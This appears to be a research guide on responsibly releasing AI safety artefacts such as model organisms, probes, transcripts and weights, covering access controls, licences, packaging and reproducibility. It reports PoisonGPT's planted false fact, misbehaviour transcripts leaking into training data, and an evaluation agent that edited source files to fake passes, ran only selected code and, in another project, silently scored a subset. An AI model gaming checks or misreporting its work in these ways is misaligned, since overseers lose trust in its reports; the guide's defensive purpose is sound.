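The model trained on harmful advice resembles the released model organisms for emergent misalignment. Someone who wants to cause harm gains little from a model that recommends reckless investments. A more likely victim is a person who downloads the model without knowing what it is and follows its advice, so a prominent warning does more good than secrecy. The data needs a little more protection than the model, because developers could accidentally train on it. If the data contained accurate instructions for serious harm, the texts themselves would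 be the hazard, and the authors should follow the WMDP papers in handling them.

The risk of releasing a strong model with its refusals removed depends on timing. In the first weeks after a powerful base model appears, there may be no public version without refusals, so releasing one would carry a high marginal risk. A year later there may be dozens. Even then, researchers have little reason to add another if their paper only shows that removing refusals is possible. They can publish refusal rates, scoring rules and harmless sample outputs, tell the model's developer what they found, and ask an independent group to confirm the figures. A paper about the model's internal mechanisms is a harder case, since readers need the weights to check it. Limited access is then better than publishing the weights or withholding them completely.

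### Transcripts that end up in training data

Some files are harmless to human readers but can affect later AI models. Researchers who study deception or sabotage often publish thousands of transcripts in which a model misbehaves. Developers collect training data from the web, so future models may learn from these transcripts.

In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic stated that an early version repeated details from fictional scenarios in one of its own alignment studies. The study's published transcripts had entered the training data.

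Such transcripts make up a tiny part of any large training set. Ten thousand transcripts of 1,000 tokens each total 10 million tokens, or one millionth of a 10-trillion-token training set. It is unclear how often such small amounts change a model's behaviour, beyond teaching it some odd facts. Golechha and colleagues saw misalignment rise in some models after training on documents about cheating, but those models trained on a high concentration of such documents, which should have a much stronger effect than a few files scattered through the web.

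A common precaution is a canary string, a long random identifier that authors include in their files. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. If a model can later complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on text containing it. If it can't, that proves little, because a model doesn't memorise everything in its training data.

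Canary strings work only if developers look for them, and even careful developers make mistakes. OpenAI accidentally included parts of BIG-bench, a benchmark whose files carry a canary string, in GPT-4's training data, according to its 2023 technical report. People also copy transcripts into blog posts or translate them, and usually leave the string behind. Authors can make this less likely by putting the string in every transcript as well as at the top of the file. They can also include both a string shared by many projects, which developers are more likely to filter, and a unique one, which can show whose data a model was trained on.

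Encryption protects better against crawlers, even if the password is public. According to the copy of WMDP's README on Ecosyste.ms, the project offers its questions in encrypted archives and prints the password next to the link. This hardly slows down a human reader, but a crawler that doesn't enter passwords will collect only unreadable data. The protection ends once someone unpacks the archive and posts the contents elsewhere. Encryption also doesn't protect examples printed in the paper, so authors should print only as many as readers need.

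### Altered models passed off as genuine

In 2023, the security company Mithril Security showed how someone could spread false information through a model hub. It used ROME to change a fact in the open-weight model GPT-J, then uploaded the altered model, which it called PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face under a name very similar to that of GPT-J's developer. PoisonGPT gave a false answer about the first moon landing but performed almost as well as the original on a standard benchmark.

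A benchmark score won't reliably reveal this kind of change, just as average scores concealed ROME's disabling edits. Casper and colleagues also point out that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, which makes it easier for one person to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to establish who was responsible.

Withholding editing code would do little to prevent such deception, because the ROME code is already public and ordinary fine-tuning can also change what a model outputs as fact. Authors can help more by making their own edited models easy to recognise. The model's name should indicate the edit, and its description should list what they changed and link to the original.

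Authors can also print each file's hash in the paper, so a reader who finds a copy elsewhere can check that it matches. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since the authors computed the hash, but not that the model is safe or truthful. The check helps only readers who get the hash from the authors, because someone who uploads an altered model can publish a matching hash for it too.

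## Choosing who gets access and how

Authors can share a file without making it public. They can ask downloaders to identify themselves, approve each person, email the file on request, or let others experiment on a model without giving them its weights. Tighter control makes misuse harder, but it also delays researchers trying to replicate the results, excludes some of them, and makes the rest depend on authors who may have changed jobs.

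### What access research requires

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) investigated which kinds of access AI safety researchers need. They distinguished between sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and having related material such as training data or intermediate checkpoints. They then classified 66 papers by how the researchers had accessed the models they studied.

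| Research area | Papers | Open model | Own organisation's model | API only | Several of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 | 9 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| Alignment | 19 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 15 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Robustness | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In Bucknall and Trager's sample, no alignment or interpretability paper relied on an API alone. The sample over-represents insiders, because they started with papers from five organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and added papers that cite those papers. Among the 18 purely academic papers, ten used open models and only one used a model built in-house.

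They also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all academics, said that a lack of suitable access could determine whether they pursued a project at all. One interviewee said that for interpretability "you'd need everything". Interviewees disagreed about whether an interface could allow interpretability work while hiding the weights. One thought that researchers could map where a model processes information without seeing the exact numbers, but another objected that this would still reveal how many components the model has and how large they are.

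Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies offer a research API with output probabilities, fine-tuning, related models of different sizes, more information about each model, and continued access to old versions. These core features don't include reading or changing activations, so the API would help people who evaluate models much more than people who train probes on them.

Outsiders have gained much better access to large open-weight models since 2023. Interviewees that year considered interpretability methods too immature to run on the largest models, but Nanda's team has since fitted a Jacobian lens to a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. Michaelov and colleagues found that outsiders still cannot access the internals of closed models.

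### Public download

For a public release, authors upload the files to a hub, where anyone can download them without an account. A script can fetch the same revision years later without human help. A licence is the only deterrent to misuse, but replicators don't have to wait for access and the authors have nothing further to do.

Readers can also report problems publicly, where later readers will find the answers, but few do. ICLR accepted 3,827 papers in 2025, and Hicsonmez and colleagues counted only 60 reproducibility issues on the code pages of that year's papers. The low number could mean that the code works or that hardly anyone tried it.

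People can be unable to use a file even when it is public. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a component, which makes it available, from giving people the access they need to use it. The paper divides access into resourcing (whether people can afford to run the component), technical usability (whether they have the skills and tools) and utility (whether it does what they need).

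Llama 3.1 405B shows how resourcing can limit access. Anyone who accepts Meta's terms can get the weights, but running them at 16-bit precision takes at least 11 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, which cost about $25,000 each when Solaiman and colleagues wrote. Code can be just as inaccessible if, for example, a company's training script calls an internal library, because outsiders can read the script but can't run it.

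Some of these costs have since fallen. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, fits on a single 80 GB GPU, and eligible researchers can now use Llama 3.1 405B remotely for free. Authors can also help by repeating the main experiment on a small model or including one saved activation per example.

Solaiman and colleagues point out that a simple interface lets malicious people with few technical skills use a model. A web demo of a harmful model organism could therefore carry more risk of misuse than the same model's weights on a hub page, even though people can do far more with the weights.

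### Gated repositories

A gated repository is a hub page whose files users can download only after accepting terms or gaining approval. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, access works as follows:

1. The owner turns on access requests, chooses automatic or manual approval, and may add conditions and questions, such as the user's country or intended use.
2. The user logs in, opens the page in a browser, agrees to share a username and email address, and answers any questions.
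3. With automatic approval, the user gets access immediately. With manual approval, the request stays pending until the owner accepts or rejects it.
4. The user downloads the files in the browser, or with a script that supplies an access token.

The owner can download a list of everyone who requested access, with their username, full name, email address, request time and status. Approval is individual, so each member of a laboratory needs their own. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes similar gates for datasets, which let authors leave a model open and restrict only its training data.

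#### Automatic approval

Automatic approval admits anyone with an account, even a new one under a false name, so it does little to prevent deliberate misuse. It does keep out crawlers that don't log in, and it shows a warning to people who might otherwise mistake a model organism for an ordinary chatbot. The owner can also email users if the files turn out to be faulty.

Requesting access takes a replicator about a minute and reveals their username and email address to the authors. This can identify a reviewer during anonymous peer review, so conference reviewers need a separate anonymous copy or an account that doesn't identify them.

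#### Manual approval

Manual approval lets the owner reject applicants, but the owner has to check what they claim. The Stanford Shah Lab, for example, hosts medical models and asks applicants for details such as valid ethics training. Approving everyone with a plausible affiliation delays access without adding much security.

Some users have had trouble getting access to gated models. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a forum user describes waiting for access to several Llama models without knowing how long approval would take. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, another user reports getting the model through Meta's website but being unable to get it on Hugging Face. These two cases don't establish how often requests fail.

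A rejected user can't apply again. The Stanford lab adds in its forum post *Gated Models* that the website gave owners no place to enter a reason for the rejection, and that reasons sent through the API didn't appear to the user. An applicant who made a small mistake on the form could be locked out without knowing why. Owners can avoid this by emailing the applicant before rejecting the request.

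Someone trying to replicate a paper also depends on someone reading the access requests. For an organisation's models, Hugging Face by default emails the first five administrators, who may all have left by the time a request arrives. Authors can have notifications sent to a shared address and choose a date when approval becomes automatic. Hugging Face says owners commonly gate early research models temporarily before a wider release.

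Requesting access to a suite one model at a time could take dozens of requests. AuditBench, for instance, has 56 models built on Llama alone. Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes how one request can cover a whole collection, including models added later. Only organisations with an Enterprise subscription can use this feature, and they must own every model and dataset in the collection. In 2026, Hugging Face's *Document org-member gating option for gated repos* added instructions for extending a gate to members of the owner's organisation, which is useful if only part of a laboratory should have a hazardous file.

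#### Why the owner can't take a file back

An owner can block any user at any time without notice. The block prevents further downloads from that repository, but it doesn't affect files already on the user's computer. The user can still pass a downloaded model to others or run it offline, where, as Solaiman and colleagues note, nobody can monitor it.

An owner who approves a user is therefore accepting every later use of the files, including uses by people the owner never approved. Another forum member told the user whose Llama requests were pending to try ungated copies uploaded by Unsloth, a company that makes fine-tuning software. If one approved user uploads a copy elsewhere, the gate mainly inconveniences honest users, who may end up with an altered file.

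### Requests to the authors

Some papers list their files as "available on request". The reader emails the corresponding author, explains the project, and receives a link if the author agrees. The author can ask detailed questions and refuse anyone, so this method stops about the same misuse as manual gating. It is much worse for replicators because requests often fail.

*Repeatability in Computer Systems Research* (Collberg and Proebsting, 2016) came closest to testing whether machine learning researchers share code on request. Collberg and Proebsting emailed requests for the code behind 263 computing papers after failing to find it online, and obtained it for 87 of them, or 33%. *An Empirical Analysis of Journal Policy Effectiveness for Computational Reproducibility* (Stodden, Seiler and Ma, 2018) reported a similar result for computational papers in *Science*. The journal required researchers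 to share data and code, but only 36% of 180 requests produced any.

The success rate can be far lower. *Many Researchers Were Not Compliant with Their Published Data Sharing Statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) describes requests to researchers who had written in 1,792 biomedical and health papers that they would share their data. Only 254 replied, and 122 (6.8%) sent the data. Medical data often raises privacy problems that code doesn't, so the computing figures are probably a better guide to requests for probes or adapters. None of these studies tested requests for model weights.

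Requests for a paper's data are less likely to succeed as the paper ages. For *The Availability of Research Data Declines Rapidly with Article Age*, Vines, Albert and colleagues (2014) requested data from 516 biology papers that were 2 to 22 years old and received about a fifth of it. Among authors who reported what had happened to their data, the odds that it still existed fell by 17% with each year of the paper's age. At that rate, data with an 80% chance of still existing (odds of 4 to 1) would have a 38% chance ten years later (odds of 4 × 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.62).

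Authors' statements about availability can be unreliable even when readers don't have to request access. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), a study of checklists at language-processing conferences, found that 47.5% of accepted papers reported a link to code, but correcting for false reports lowered the estimate to 32.8%.

A manually gated repository gives authors the same control over access as email, and it also keeps the file in a fixed place, records when each person asked, and lets a colleague take over. Authors who want to screen readers should therefore use one. Those who must handle requests themselves should state the conditions in advance and name a second contact. SecureBio's form for the WMDP biology papers is better than a promise of access in a paper because an organisation runs it and applicants can see what it requires.

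### Remote access to internals

A remote service can let researchers read and change a model's activations while the weights stay on the operator's computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, does this for open-weight models. *NNsight and NDIF* describes the process:

1. On their own computer, the researcher writes an experiment with NNsight, a Python library. The library downloads a "meta" version of the model, which has the structure but not the weights.
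2. NNsight converts the experiment into an intervention graph, a record of each operation and the point in the model where it reads or changes something.
3. NDIF receives the graph and runs it on a copy of the model that is already loaded.
4. The researcher gets back only the values they marked for saving.

In one demonstration, a researcher sets three neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to a fixed value, which makes the model output words with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". The same code runs locally or remotely, depending on one setting. Researchers can also compute gradients and run training loops, which lets them fit probes.

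Many people can share one loaded model because each person's changes apply only to their own experiment. This saves time and hardware. In the developers' tests, a standard intervention ran faster on NDIF than on a dedicated machine for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

#### How much it protects

The operator of a remote service can log experiments, limit their number, and end a user's access to the model by closing the account. A gated repository offers none of these controls once the user has downloaded the model.

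NDIF hosts models whose weights are already open, so its safeguards don't have to keep the weights secret. Users work with a copy of the parameters, so they can't damage the shared model. NDIF also relies on Hugging Face's gates, since users must be able to download a model's meta version to submit an experiment. A service for secret weights would need stricter limits to stop users from saving weight matrices or collecting enough outputs to train an imitation.

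NDIF also does not give access to closed models such as Claude. Its developers think it is technically feasible for companies to adopt the system and have encouraged them to. Anthropic has an internal tool, Garçon, for inspecting models remotely, but it runs whatever code the researcher submits, so each user needs a separate copy of the model.

#### What it costs a replicator

NDIF is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, its computers are only for research and educational users with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. A student in Nairobi with neither can use NNsight, but has to supply the GPUs. The US National Science Foundation funds NDIF, and if a loss of funding shut down the service, nobody could check results that can be replicated only there.

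Remote access lets people without the necessary hardware use a public checkpoint, while others can still download it. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B among its models and offers to deploy others on demand, including checkpoints. Researchers releasing a 70-billion-parameter model organism could upload the weights and test that their code works on NDIF. If they don't want to distribute a checkpoint, they could run their own server, since the NDIF code is public, but they would have to add the protections for secret weights themselves.

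### Named partners only

The most restrictive way to share a model is to give access only to a few chosen outside researchers. They agree in writing with the authors on what they may do with the model, how they will secure the files and what they may publish. They then test the model on the authors' computers, or test a protected copy, and report the results.

Sharing only with selected partners prevents almost all misuse by strangers, although a partner could still leak or lose a copy. Everyone else has to trust the partners' assessment of the work, and the authors chose those partners. A confidentiality agreement may also stop partners from publishing the details others need to assess their conclusions.

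Bucknall and Trager suggest that a board independent of the company's own research decide who gets access. They would give each project only the access it needs and reserve the most sensitive kinds for researchers who have earned more trust. They also describe a proposal from OpenMined, a privacy organisation, in which outsiders write test code against a mock model before the code runs remotely on the real one. This widens the group of possible testers, but a mock model won't prepare them for unexpected behaviour in the real one.

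Another drawback of selecting partners by expertise, Solaiman and colleagues warn, is that it may overlook contributions nobody foresaw. Outsiders who wanted to try their tools on Anthropic's auditing-game model, for instance, had to build their own version of it.

Authors who share a model with partners should say publicly who had access, what the partners could do with the model, and whether the authors could veto the partners' findings. The authors should also give the partners enough access to test the paper's central claim.

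### The biosecurity argument for controlled repositories

Biologists have debated these arrangements in detail because some AI tools could help people design dangerous pathogens. In *Disseminating biological AI models*, Gitter (2025) argues for open release by default, citing the benefits of public tools such as AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures. If researchers identify a specific biosecurity risk, he considers a controlled-access repository suitable for the model and data. He argues that researchers should anticipate which models would be too risky even for such a repository and not do that work.

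The last step follows from the fact that access control can fail. A controlled repository limits how many people have a file, but any of them could lose or misuse it, and someone could steal the original. If a single copy in the wrong hands could cause a catastrophe, no approval process is reliable enough.

The rule is hardest to apply when nobody expects the danger. Researchers may discover a model's harmful ability only after training it, when it is too late to decide not to build it. They can still stop the work, restrict access to existing copies and withhold the details of how they trained it. The rule is easier to apply to a model organism, because researchers choose its behaviour beforehand and can replace a hazardous skill with a harmless one.

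Gitter also warns against mixing biosecurity with commercial interests. A company that wants to keep a model private for profit has a reason to exaggerate the model's dangers, and readers can't easily tell whether the company withheld it for safety or for profit.

Controlled repositories need ongoing work, while an open release needs little or none. Gitter considers Hugging Face's gates "quite good" but finds that Zenodo, a general research archive, lacks some desirable features for restricted records. In *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, says government funders should support platforms with managed access. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes matching access to a tool's risk.

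Such rules affect only developers who choose to follow them. Gitter told a workshop, whose proceedings the National Academies published, that many developers don't care about publications and post their models wherever they like, so a journal can't impose conditions on them. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds documented safeguards for just 3.2% of the biological AI models it surveyed.

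None of these proposals measures how much misuse a controlled repository prevents. They are mainly useful to interpretability and alignment researchers for handling the few files that contain hazardous knowledge.

### Licences and law

A licence sets out what people may do with a file but doesn't physically stop them from doing anything else. It can deter companies and universities, which have lawyers and reputations, more easily than anonymous users. Solaiman and colleagues note that customised licences are hard for ordinary users to understand and can be difficult to enforce.

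Authors who modify a model must also follow the base model's licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 requires anyone who distributes a derivative model to include the licence, display "Built with Llama", begin the model's name with "Llama" and follow Meta's acceptable-use policy. Google's terms for Gemma 3 require distributors to pass its use restrictions on to recipients. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers OLMo and many Qwen models, mainly requires distributors to keep the notices and state what they changed. Researchers who plan to release a checkpoint should read the licence before choosing a base model.

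It is less clear whether such terms cover a probe, which contains none of the base model's weights. Authors can avoid confusion by stating the probe's and base model's licences separately.

Some licences also exclude users by location. Meta does not license the vision models in Llama 3.2 to people and companies based in the European Union. For gated models with such terms, Hugging Face can block EU users by IP address, but this also shuts out European researchers who want to replicate the results.

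The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document their models and have a copyright policy, among other duties. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification. If the computing power used to train the original is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

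Most research fine-tunes are far below this limit. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. For Llama 3.3 70B, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all its weights on 50 million tokens takes about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 1/100,000 of the limit.

The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A checkpoint that anyone may download and use commercially might not qualify, so the compute limit is the safer argument. Separate rules apply to people who turn a model into a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants.

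### Matching files to arrangements

When two arrangements would prevent about the same misuse, authors should choose the one that depends less on their own involvement. The table assumes they have already decided the file is worth sharing.

| File | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, evaluation code, and most probes and steering vectors | Public download | They add little risk, and replicators need them immediately |
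| Model organism with a harmless quirk | Public download with a clear label | Screening users would prevent almost no harm |
| Model organism trained on harmful advice | Public download or automatic approval | A gate adds a warning and a way to contact users, with almost no delay |
| Harmful-advice training data | Encrypted archive, with automatic approval if useful | The main risk is that crawlers collect it for training |
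| Checkpoint with a supposedly durable safeguard | Public download, if the base model is already public | The claim is about people who have the weights |
| Very large checkpoint with little added risk | Public download plus remote access | Many readers can't afford the hardware |
| Hazardous-knowledge corpus | Manual approval by an organisation | Someone must check applicants for years, and copies can't be recalled |
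| Strong model without refusals, needed to test a claim about its internals | Remote access with strict export limits, or named partners | Testers need activations, but a downloaded copy could spread |
| Closed model's activations | Named partners, or a remote service if the company offers one | Only the company can give access |

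## Packaging, hosting and testing the release

Files that work on the authors' computers may fail or give different numbers on a reader's, because the authors' computers hold cached models, private files and particular library versions that are undocumented. To package a release, authors record or include everything their results depend on, then ask someone else to run the release on a machine that has none of these dependencies.

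### Pinning the base model and software

Pinning a dependency means naming one exact version of it. On Hugging Face, a script that gives only a model's name downloads whatever version is newest when it runs. The script can instead specify a revision, which can be a branch, a tag or a commit hash (a 40-character identifier for one state of all the files in a repository). The repository's owner can update a branch or move a tag, but a commit hash always refers to the same files.

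Owners rarely replace a published model's weights, but they do correct its configuration, tokeniser and chat template. A reader who downloads the corrected files gets slightly different scores with no error message.

Even a pinned template can produce different prompts. The template for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models inserts the current date into the system prompt if the software can supply it, and otherwise inserts 26 July 2024. The same question can therefore give different activations on different days, or with different versions of the Transformers library. Authors can set a fixed date and publish one fully formatted prompt with its token IDs. If a reader's software produces the same IDs, the template and tokeniser match for that prompt.

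If the owner removes the base model, an adapter or probe becomes useless to anyone without a copy. In August 2024, for example, Runway removed the popular image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. Scripts that loaded it by name stopped working until users pointed them to a copy under another account. Authors can archive the base model themselves if its licence allows. Otherwise, they can publish the hashes of its files so that readers can check that a copy is genuine.

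Authors also need to record library versions, most of which are missing from Jayabahu's probe study. A lock file lists the exact version of every package, including the packages that other packages need. A container image bundles the packages with most of the operating system, but still relies on the reader's GPU and driver.

Interpretability libraries can also change a model's activations. By default, version 2 of TransformerLens rewrites a model's weights as it loads them. In GPT-2, for example, it removes the mean from everything the blocks add to the residual stream. The model's predictions stay the same, but its activations change, so a probe fitted on activations from the Transformers library may give wrong scores in TransformerLens. Authors should publish the loading options as well as the library version.

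### Saving weights in a format that can't run code

Many older PyTorch checkpoints use pickle, Python's own format for saving objects. When Python loads a pickle file, it follows instructions in the file, and an attacker can include one that runs any program. A reader who opens a malicious checkpoint could have their passwords stolen before they use the model. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch by default loads only weights and simple data from such files, but older versions don't do this by default.

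Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores tensors (arrays of numbers) without any executable code. The first eight bytes of a file give the length of the header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The numbers fill the rest of the file.

Probes are easy to overlook when packaging a release. Researchers often fit them with the Python library scikit-learn and save them with pickle, but the resulting file may not load correctly in a later version of scikit-learn. Authors can instead save a linear probe's weights and bias in a safetensors file and list the layer, token position and threshold in a small text file beside it.

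Safetensors protects only the weights file. Some models also need Python code from their repository, which the Transformers library runs only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Readers should inspect that code before enabling this option, and authors should pin its revision.

Authors also need to save the version of the weights that produced their results. Suppose they ran their tests with a separate adapter but upload a merged model, with the adapter's changes added to the base weights. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so saving the merged model in that format rounds away a change of 0.00005 to a weight of that size. The merged model may behave almost identically, but a reader looking for small changes in the weights would find some of them missing.

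### Hashes, the model card and the tag

The usual hash for files is SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Llama 3.3 70B comes in 30 weight files, so a paper about a modified version would have to print a long list of hashes. Authors can instead put all the hashes in one text file and print only that file's hash. A reader first checks the text file's hash against the paper, then checks each download's hash against the list.

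A hash mismatch doesn't always mean that the weights differ. The download may be incomplete, or someone may have split the same weights into files of a different size, which changes every hash. Readers who suspect this can load both copies and compare the weights.

A model card is the description on a model's hub page, saved in the repository as a README file. People often find a model through search and never open the paper, so the card should include:

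- what each file is and which claim in the paper it supports
- the base model's name and revision, and the licences for both models
- any behaviour that the researchers planted or removed
- a short script that loads the files, with its expected output
- the hardware, memory and time needed to repeat the main result
- known faults, and any files the authors have withheld

The card also has structured fields at the top. If authors fill in the base model field, Hugging Face lists their model among the versions derived from that base model.

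When the card is finished, the authors tag the repository, for example as "paper-v1", and print the tag and commit hash in the paper. They can't put the commit hash in the card because editing the card would change the hash. They should give later corrections new tags and keep the old files available. TAR's two checkpoints behaved so differently that a result is hard to interpret unless readers know which one it describes.

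### Depositing a permanent copy

A link to a hub page stops working if the owner deletes the page. A digital object identifier (DOI) is a permanent code that redirects to the file's current location. Hugging Face can issue a DOI for a repository and then restricts the owner's ability to delete or rename the repository, but the files still exist in only one place.

The research archive Zenodo also issues DOIs, one for each version of a deposit and another that always leads to the newest version. A paper should cite the DOI for the exact version, which authors can reserve before publishing the deposit and include in the model card. By default, Zenodo accepts up to 50 GB per deposit, which is enough for almost any probe or edit and for the 6.6 GB adapter described earlier, but not for a full 141 GB checkpoint. For a large model, authors can archive the adapter, the recipe and the hashes, and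 ask whether their university's repository can take the rest.

Code needs a permanent copy as well. Zenodo can automatically archive each release of a GitHub repository. Software Heritage, a non-profit archive, collects public source code and gives every version its own identifier.

### Having an outsider run it

Last, someone outside the project installs and runs the release using only the paper and its public links. They should use a new or rented machine, without the authors' login details or any cached downloads. Otherwise the script might load a private model through an author's account, or read a dataset that exists only on an author's disk.

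Most missing files cause an immediate error that names the file. Readers notice others only when they look for a particular experiment. *The Story is Not the Science* gives two examples from published interpretability projects, as of January 2026. One, on erasing concepts from language models, lacked the code for its probe analysis and its tests of robustness to attack, although its paper reported results for both. Another, on how models track characters' beliefs, included a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing closing bracket.

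Fallback code can hide a failure. In one AI-generated project, the script switched to GPT-2 Medium if the intended model failed to load. A reader with a broken download could then get plausible results from the wrong model. Release scripts should stop with an error instead.

The tester should write down every question they have to ask. The authors then add the answers to the documentation, tag the corrected version and have the tester start again from an empty machine.

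### Why the same files can give different numbers

A model may produce different text each time it runs, even if it always chooses the most probable token, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding.

Suppose a computer adds 256, 1 and 1 and rounds to bfloat16 after each step. Adding 256 and 1 gives 257, which bfloat16 can't store, so it rounds to 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If the computer adds the two ones first, it gets 2, and the total is 258. GPUs usually keep running totals at higher precision, so real differences are much smaller. But if two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and all the text after that point may differ.

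Batch size, the number of prompts processed together, helps explain why the order of additions changes from run to run, which rounding alone doesn't fully explain. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites work by He and others at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which found that a GPU program can give identical results every time its inputs have the same shape. However, the software on a server may split up its calculations differently depending on the batch size, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the difference doesn't come from random numbers. Batch size matters even on a single GPU, so *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) tests batches of 2 to 16 prompts.

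*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. According to the summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), accuracy in bfloat16 on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, varied by up to 9%, and output length by up to 9,000 tokens. With reasoning models, the outputs diverged on almost every problem within about the first 100 tokens. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 percentage points, and scores on a larger test would probably vary less.

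Calculating at 32-bit precision removed most of the differences, but it doubles the memory needed for the weights compared with 16-bit precision, from 141 to 282 GB for Llama 3.3 70B. Another solution is software that gives the same result whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's version slows matrix multiplication by about 20%, and its results can still differ between GPU architectures. Authors should therefore report the GPU type and number, the batch size, the precision and the inference software.

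Probe scores on a fixed text should vary much less than generated answers, because the model reads the same tokens on every machine and small errors can't change the text. If an evaluation uses generated answers, authors can publish them so that readers can score the same text.

Authors should also state how much readers should expect their results to differ from the published ones. Suppose a model organism misbehaves in 20% of answers, and two people each sample 200 answers at random. In 19 cases out of 20, their results will differ by no more than about 8 percentage points by chance. A reader who gets 25% has no reason to suspect the release, but one who gets 45% should check the template, precision and base model.

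### What MechEvalAgent found

*The Story is Not the Science*, by researchers at the University of Chicago and Carnegie Mellon University, tests how far an AI agent can take over the outsider's role. The team built MechEvalAgent from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and applied it to 30 interpretability projects. Ten were human-written repositories for published papers, including the original ROME code. An AI research agent produced the other 20, ten by repeating established studies and ten by investigating open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm.

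MechEvalAgent answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions in three areas:

- coherence, such as whether the conclusions match the results
- reproducibility, such as whether the code runs and gives the reported numbers
- generalisability, such as whether a finding predicts what happens in another model

To test reproducibility, an agent repeats the experiments in a fresh session without seeing the original report, so it can't copy the conclusions. A separate agent then compares the results, allowing a deviation of up to 5%. The team ran every evaluation three times and counted an item as failed if it failed in any run.

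Over 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. The paper gives no separate reproducibility figure for the ten human-written repositories, but at least eight of them must have had a reproducibility failure, because over 90% of 30 means at least 28 projects.

| | Agent-made repeats of known studies | Agent-made work on open questions | Human-written repositories |
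|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average pass rate on checklist items | 75.0% | 75.7% | 78.9% |
| Projects that report uncertainty or significance adequately | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Agreement between MechEvalAgent and the human judge | 86.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Average time for a human check | 1.0 hour | 2.3 hours | 3.35 hours |
| Typical time for MechEvalAgent | Under 30 minutes | Under 30 minutes | About an hour |

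The 90% figure overstates the problem, because some of the failures don't prevent anyone from reproducing a result. The reproducibility items include whether any block of code repeats another and whether every block contributes to the project's goal. MechEvalAgent and the human judges agreed on repeated code in only 30% to 40% of projects. A block that fails to run also counts against a project, although the research agent often fixed such errors in a later block. Requiring all three runs to pass raises the failure rate further. When the team used the majority verdict instead, more items passed and overall agreement with the human judges rose to 89.4%.

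Some of the failures were serious. In an agent-made study of how a model completes acronyms, the reported score was 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The research agent had scored only the first 20 examples without saying so. According to the report from another project, a circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although the circuit's measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's. A reader could find this unsupported claim by comparing the report with the saved results, but would have to inspect or run the code to find that the acronym study had left out examples.

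The human judges found 87 issues. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, plus 51 that the judges had missed, while the other 20 came from the judges alone. One of those 20 concerned a score for a single neuron that the report presented as an average over a whole multilingual task, when it came from the translation test alone. (An appendix gives averages that would add up to about 137 issues unique to MechEvalAgent. That is close to the 138 found by either side, so the averages probably cover all issues.)

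The evidence for the 51 additional issues is limited. Three of the paper's authors judged them, with only one checking each project. The same three later rated MechEvalAgent's explanations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but no independent group confirmed that the issues were real. MechEvalAgent also had three attempts at each project, while a human had one.

There is better evidence that running the code matters. When the evaluator could only read the files, it marked too many items as failed, so its agreement with the judges fell to about 45% on average.

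Researchers should treat an agent's pass with some suspicion. In early trials, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, even though it was instructed not to. The team restricted its access and used version control to detect changes. Even then, it sometimes ran selected functions instead of the whole script, or altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. Anyone using such a tool should give it a read-only copy of the release and check what it ran. An hour of automated checking is still worthwhile, because it can find missing files before a colleague spends an afternoon on the release.

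### Depending on one hub

Users share more than 3 million models on Hugging Face, according to NVIDIA, so a file without a clear label can be nearly impossible to identify. In September 2025, the Hugging Face page of FAR AI, an alignment research non-profit, listed 3,821 models. Many had names such as "pineapple-oskar_005ga_rm_training", and most entries showed little else except the date of the last update. People outside FAR AI can't tell from such an entry whether the model belongs to a paper or was an abandoned attempt.

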